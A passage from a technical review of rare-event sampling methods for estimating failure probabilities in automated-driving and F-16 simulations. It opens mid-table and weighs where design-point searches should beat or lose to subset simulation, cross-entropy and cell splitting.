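| Cell splitting, braking | 2 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 27% | own samples | 400% |
| Cross-entropy, motorway, any collision | 275 plus noise, 3 changed | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 190,000 | 4% | own samples | 30% |
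| Cross-entropy, motorway, car ahead | about 260 plus noise, 7 changed | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 3% | own samples | 19% |
| Low-rank mixture, four flat boundaries | 60 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3% | reference | 19% |
| Low-rank mixture, F-16 | 202 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69,000 | 80% | reference | 15% |

The scenarios, probabilities and definitions of failure differ too much to rank the methods against each other, so each row supports only a comparison with brute force. In those comparisons, the results were least encouraging for the simulated systems that had a proper reference. The large gains on driving scenarios were all calculated from the methods' own samples.

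### Where a design-point search should win

The traffic-jam study is the only direct comparison on a driving scenario found so far. In that study, sampling around design points needed fewer runs than adaptive importance sampling. For subset simulation, cell splitting and the cross-entropy method, we have to infer how a design-point search would compare from what each method requires.

The advantage of design-point sampling over subset simulation should be largest for very small failure probabilities. With a flat boundary, design-point sampling needs about 420 runs for 10% accuracy at a probability of 10⁻⁴ and about 690 at 10⁻⁹, plus the runs used to find the design point. Subset simulation adds a level each time the probability falls by a factor of ten. Even if the runs at each level were independent, it would need about 13,000 runs at 10⁻⁴ and 66,000 at 10⁻⁹. Its chains produce correlated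 runs, so the real numbers are higher.

Having few continuous parameters also helps. With four, a search with ten updates takes only 50 runs, even with finite differences. If the margin is also nearly monotonic, the search is likely to end at the design point that matters, and there are fewer places where it could miss another one.

Logical rules about simulation outcomes can matter more than the choice of sampler. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, simulated every combination of 67 glance durations and 15 braking levels for 44 reconstructed rear-end crashes, which gave them an exact reference. They then used such rules to narrow down which combinations to sample. This cut the error by up to 90% for a sampler that uses machine learning to choose its runs. Ordinary importance sampling did just as well with the rules. About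 38.5% of the simulations without a safety system ended in a crash, so the study provides little evidence about rare failures.

### Where it should lose

A simulator that returns only pass or fail rules out a gradient search and also hampers the other methods in this section. Subset simulation could not rank the safe runs, and the cross-entropy method and cell splitting would have nothing to guide their search until they happened to hit a failure. In that case, the main alternative is brute-force simulation.

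The rival methods should have a clear advantage when the margin takes a range of values but does not vary smoothly. Subset simulation only needs to rank runs, so it can cope with jumps caused by emergency braking and with the many cut-ins that have no brake threat number, either of which could make a gradient search fail.

Methods that keep many samples have an advantage when there are several failure regions. The cut-in study started 1,000 chains at its second level, and at a later level the severe crashes in one search formed three groups of paths. A single gradient search would have reached at most one of these groups. Even many chains can miss a region, as the earlier test with four equal design points showed.

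Long disturbance sequences are difficult for almost every method. The low-rank mixtures did worse than brute force on the F-16, although neural bridge sampling reached a 10% error on a rocket with 100 inputs. A design-point search would also have to treat every random draw as an input, which would add more than 7,000 inputs per run in Jesenski's traffic simulation. The cross-entropy method avoided this by leaving the noise random.

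An analyst could apply this idea to a design-point method by switching off the noise, searching over the few inputs that matter most, and then switching the noise back on for sampling. The weights would involve only the inputs whose distribution had changed, so the estimate would remain unbiased. The method would need many more runs if the noise, rather than those few inputs, caused most of the failures.
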